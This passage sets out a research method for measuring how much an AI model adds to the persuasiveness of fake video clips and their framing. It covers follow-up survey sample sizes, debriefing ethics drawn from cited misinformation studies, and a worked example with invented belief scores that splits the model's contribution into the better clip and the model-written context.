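Some effects of a frame, such as the sleeper effect, appear only after a delay, so evaluators should ask the same questions again some weeks later. If 70% of participants return, getting 784 answers per cell in the second survey requires 1,120 people per cell in the first.

Participants also have a right to learn that the clip was fake, which conflicts with the delay. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that the usual closing statement often fails. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points, and hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher among people who read a standard debrief before answering. A full fact-check immediately after the questions, with a button that people pressed to confirm they had seen false information,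 worked much better. But if participants were debriefed immediately, the later survey would measure the effect of the debrief.

Inventing the people and events eases this conflict, because participants can't vote against a minister who doesn't exist. Clayton and colleagues also found that standard debriefs worked more consistently on non-political myths. Using a real outlet's name still poses a risk. Greene and colleagues warn that false beliefs are more likely to survive a debrief when people trust the source. An invented outlet would avoid this, but researchers would have to describe its reputation to participants, which seems to produce unrealistically large effects. It may be better to use a real outlet with its permission and state in the debrief that it never published the clip.

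The debrief should identify each clip the participant saw as fake or genuine. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports an experiment with 896 Americans in which only a debrief with specific fact-checks reduced belief in false news. A standard debrief slightly lowered belief in true news.

People who leave early are the main practical problem. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that anyone who closes the browser never sees the debrief or gets the chance to withdraw their data. Greene and colleagues recommend getting consent at the start to send everyone a link to the debrief when the study ends, and adding an exit button that leads to it. They found that fewer than 30% of 346 papers on misinformation reported any debriefing, although many researchers had debriefed people without reporting it. William & Mary's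 *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* explains that deceiving participants changes the required elements of informed consent, so an ethics board must decide whether to allow it in studies that aren't exempt from full review.

Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after a detailed debrief and found that they had become less likely to believe both the fake stories they had seen and new ones. This is good for participants, but evaluators will need to recruit new people to test the next version of a model.

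### Separating the model's contribution from the frame's

Evaluators can vary who wrote the context around the clip to find out how much of a frame's effect to attribute to the model. Some participants see no context, some see context that a person wrote in a fixed time, and some see context that the model under test wrote. The averages below are invented and use the same belief scale.

| Clip | No context | Human-written context | Model-written context |
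|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New model | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

For the new model's clip, human-written context adds 0.8 points and model-written context adds 1.1. A forger could get 0.8 of those 1.1 points with human-written context, so the model's writing accounts for only the other 0.3.

A forger without the new model could combine the older generator's clip with human-written context and reach a belief score of 3.0. Using the new model for both the clip and the context raises the score to 3.9, so the model adds 0.9 points in total, about 0.6 from the better clip and 0.3 from the writing. A test of the clips alone would have found a difference of only 0.2 (2.8 − 2.6), because it would leave out both the model's writing and the extra effect a better clip has when it comes with context.

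The split depends slightly on the order of the steps. Changing the context first, while keeping the older clip, gives 0.2 for the writing and 0.7 for the clip. The total is the same in either order, so evaluators should report it along with a range for each part.

The choice of human writers also affects the result, since the model's writing would look more dangerous next to a hurried volunteer's than next to an experienced writer's. Evaluators should set the writers' skill level, time limit and text length in advance, and fix one set of instructions for the model. They shouldn't revise either text in response to participants' answers, because the aim is to estimate a difference, not to find the most effective wording. They can publish the averages without the texts.

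If the model refuses to write the context, evaluators should record the refusal and use the human-written cell to estimate the risk. In the table, refusing lowers the model's contribution from 0.9 to 0.6 points. A single survey can't measure the effect of a persona that answers strangers for months, so evaluators would need a version in which participants can reply and ask questions.
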